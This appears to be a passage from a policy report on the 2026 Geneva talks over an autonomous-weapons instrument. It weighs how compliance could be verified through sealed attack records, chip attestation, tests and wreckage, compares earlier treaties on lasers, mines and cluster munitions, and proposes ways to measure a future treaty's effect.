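| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
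| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

The loss of the word "protocol" from the Geneva mandate may matter more than the change of verb. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. That resolution specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate leaves the type of document open and no longer mentions prohibitions.

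The Group of Governmental Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW's parties must decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block a protocol.

### Was the result progress?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) likewise describes the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement. But Switzerland had supported starting negotiations once the Group finished its work, so its diplomats were defending a weaker outcome than their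 government had wanted.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is less positive about the outcome. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years.

As the critics say, states have not agreed that there will be binding rules, and a government that wants to delay can now say that everyone should wait until the end of 2028. These objections matter most, but the Swiss are right that the mandate goes further than the last one, because the Group must now draft an instrument and not just its elements. The Swiss are probably also right that nothing stronger could have won consensus that night.

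### Why inspecting the drone is not enough

Nuclear arms control has shown that inspectors can check weapons that are large, few and kept in known places. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could each make up to 18 visits a year to check the other side's missiles, bombers and warheads. Attack drones are small, numerous and easy to hide. A soldier might also need only to load a file to turn a lock-on drone into one that searches for its own targets, so an inspector who finds only lock-on software learns little about what the drone will do later.

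A definition based on capability makes inspection slightly easier, because inspectors would only have to find a search mode, without proving that anybody had used it. But an army can store the file containing that mode somewhere else and load it just before launch. In a network like Sari's, inspectors could examine every missile and find nothing unusual, because the autonomy depends on how separate programs are connected.

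Controlling the parts is also difficult, because drones like the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia use general-purpose computers. A ban on selling these computers for autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce if they passed through several resellers. It could still be worthwhile, because an army buying 50,000 computers leaves more purchase records than a workshop buying 50.

Programming help is also commercially available, as Anthropic's September 2026 report on Russian developers illustrates. An AI company can close the accounts it detects, but a developer can switch to an open-weight model on a private computer. Code is also easier to copy than hardware, so other copies of the software may exist after a computer is seized.

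Wreckage provides some evidence after an attack, but investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the list of target types only because nobody had encrypted it. Measures that protect a weapon against hackers, such as encryption, therefore also make it harder to inspect.

### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round some of these problems in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Inspectors would not have to prove that a drone was incapable of attacking alone. Instead, the army would have to be able to prove that a person had ordered each attack. The core of the scheme works roughly like this:

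1. A recorder stores what the operator saw, what the operator did, and when.
2. A computer calculates a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. The army sends the fingerprint to a treaty organisation and keeps the record itself.
4. If inspectors later question the attack, the army shows them the record. They recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches.

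The fingerprint does not reveal the record's contents, so an army could keep its tactics secret unless inspectors asked about a particular attack. The army also could not rewrite the record after learning which attack had caused a scandal.

Inspectors can look for autonomous attacks by checking a random sample of an army's attack records, as they might look for altered chips, but this works only if the army honestly files a record of every attack. To find attacks it left out, inspectors would have to use wreckage, satellite images or survivors' accounts to identify attacks, then demand the record for each. They would also need to know which army had launched the drone, which is not always obvious near a front line.

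The scheme would do less well against forged approvals. Software could generate a plausible image and a button press for every autonomous attack and send the fingerprint within seconds. An operator might also approve real targets without looking at them, though the records would at least show how long each decision took.

Sealed records are well suited to checking a rule that a person must approve each target. If a treaty instead allowed some autonomous attacks within limits, an army would need to seal the same kind of launch record that would help prosecutors. Inspectors could compare that record with where the drone came down.

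### Checking the weapon itself

Others have looked for ways to check the hardware and software directly. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers arms inspections and continuous monitoring. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Altered records; a known attack with no record | Attacks outsiders do not know about; forged or careless approvals |
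| A protected chip that reports which software is running | Replaced software on a registered drone | Unregistered drones; a second computer; a hidden function in the registered software |
| Surprise flight tests with the radio link cut | A drone that openly searches for targets | A mode that needs a code or recognises a test |
| A fuse that needs an operator's signal for each target | An attack without that signal | A rewired fuse; a forged signal |
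| Examination of wreckage | Readable target lists; missing control equipment | Encrypted software; computers that the explosion destroyed |

The chip's digital signature would show inspectors that the drone was running an approved version of the software, but not that this version was harmless. Somebody would have to examine the code to establish that, which Turkey and probably many other states would resist.

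Manufacturers can also cheat tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. A drone maker could hide a search mode in a similar way, and would have a stronger motive.

Used together, these methods would probably catch an army that relied on forbidden drones for months, because the enemy would capture some of the drones and thousands of people would know about them. A few secret drones would be much harder to find. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze argued in 1988 that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, a ban on autonomous weapons might be verifiable. The standard would not reassure civilians, since one drone in a crowded market can kill dozens of people without affecting the war.

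### Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Many weapons treaties work without strict verification. The three closest precedents differ in who joined, how narrow the ban was, and whether armies were already using the weapon.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year adopted | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
| Where states agreed it | In the CCW | Outside the CCW | Outside the CCW |
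| Already in wide use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | None joined |
| Checks | No inspection system | Annual reports; members can request a fact-finding mission | Annual reports; members can ask one another for explanations |

The major powers accepted the ban on blinding lasers partly because they gave up little. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers. An equally narrow rule on autonomous weapons might get similar support, though armies would probably give up more.

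Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which is good evidence that a treaty can change what armies own even without the United States, Russia or China. Recent withdrawals from the treaty show that some governments will leave when they feel threatened. A state can prove it has destroyed mines by letting witnesses watch, but it can't prove in the same way that it has given up a weapon's autonomous mode, because it could delete the software in front of them and keep a copy.

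The cluster-munition ban shows how a treaty can allow some weapons that select their own targets, but set limits on number and weight that an inspector can check by counting and weighing. It exempts a munition that releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This exemption allows artillery shells whose submunitions search the ground for a vehicle and attack it.

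Rules on drones could similarly cap warhead weight, or cap battery capacity or fuel to limit roughly how long a drone can search. Soldiers could fit a larger battery, but an inspector could more easily measure a battery than verify that an army intends to switch off a search after ten minutes. Physical measurements would not show whether a drone's software targets people as well as vehicles, so the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would depend more on records and investigations.

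### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, either in a separate process, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or through the UN General Assembly. The UN Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons calls the Assembly the most inclusive forum, according to Spoiler Alert's *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

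The Assembly has bypassed a veto before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. A week later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because it won 122 votes but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

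Voluntary pledges would be easier to agree on, but they have also been losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of commitments at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next set, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, which argues in Geneva for voluntary norms, did not attend a UN exchange on military AI in June 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) notes.

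The main objection to a treaty without the major military powers is that it would restrain the wrong countries. Russia would keep its drones, while a treaty member on its border might give up weapons it needed. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* observes that few states are ready to prohibit what they increasingly see as the future of warfare. If most members had no plans to build such weapons, the treaty would change little on the battlefield.

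A treaty could still affect non-members through trade and alliances. Members could forbid their companies to export the weapons or to knowingly sell parts and software to anyone building them. They could also refuse to help an ally carry out a forbidden attack, and ban their own police from using the weapons. These measures would have more effect if the members included several countries that make drones, sensors or chips in large numbers, but those countries also have the most to lose by joining.

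A separate treaty could exist alongside the Geneva talks. The CCW's weaker rules on mines still bind the United States, Russia and China, although many other states have banned anti-personnel mines altogether. Supporters could aim for a similar result here, in which willing states ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and everyone in the CCW accepts more modest limits. This seems better than waiting until 2028 for a protocol that one government can block, provided that the members nearest to Russia can still use the remotely piloted and lock-on drones they rely on.

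### What would show that a treaty works?

Governments could test the inspections before signing a treaty. Engineers could toss a coin for each of 40 drones to decide whether to hide a search mode in it. Inspectors would then examine the drones with only the access the treaty would allow. If they merely guessed, they would classify 30 or more correctly only about once in 900 trials, so a score that high would show that the inspections work better than chance. The engineers should try as hard to hide the search mode as a real cheat would, and a second trial should let them remove the software before the inspectors arrive.

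Once the treaty was in force, evidence of its success would include a state cancelling a planned weapon, removing an autonomous mode, or refusing an export it would previously have approved. The number of members would be a poor measure, and it would be a bad sign if members relabelled their drones as "supervised" or "semi-autonomous" without changing how the drones worked.

Investigators could also track what armies use by examining a random sample of recovered drones every few months and publishing the share that had software for attacking people without an operator's approval. They would need to begin before the treaty took effect to know whether the share had fallen. A fall might mean only that armies had learned to encrypt their software, so investigators should report separately how many drones had software they could not read.

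Violations would not necessarily show that the treaty had failed, since every law of war is sometimes broken. A better test would be whether other members investigated the violations, and whether members stayed in the treaty when they felt threatened.
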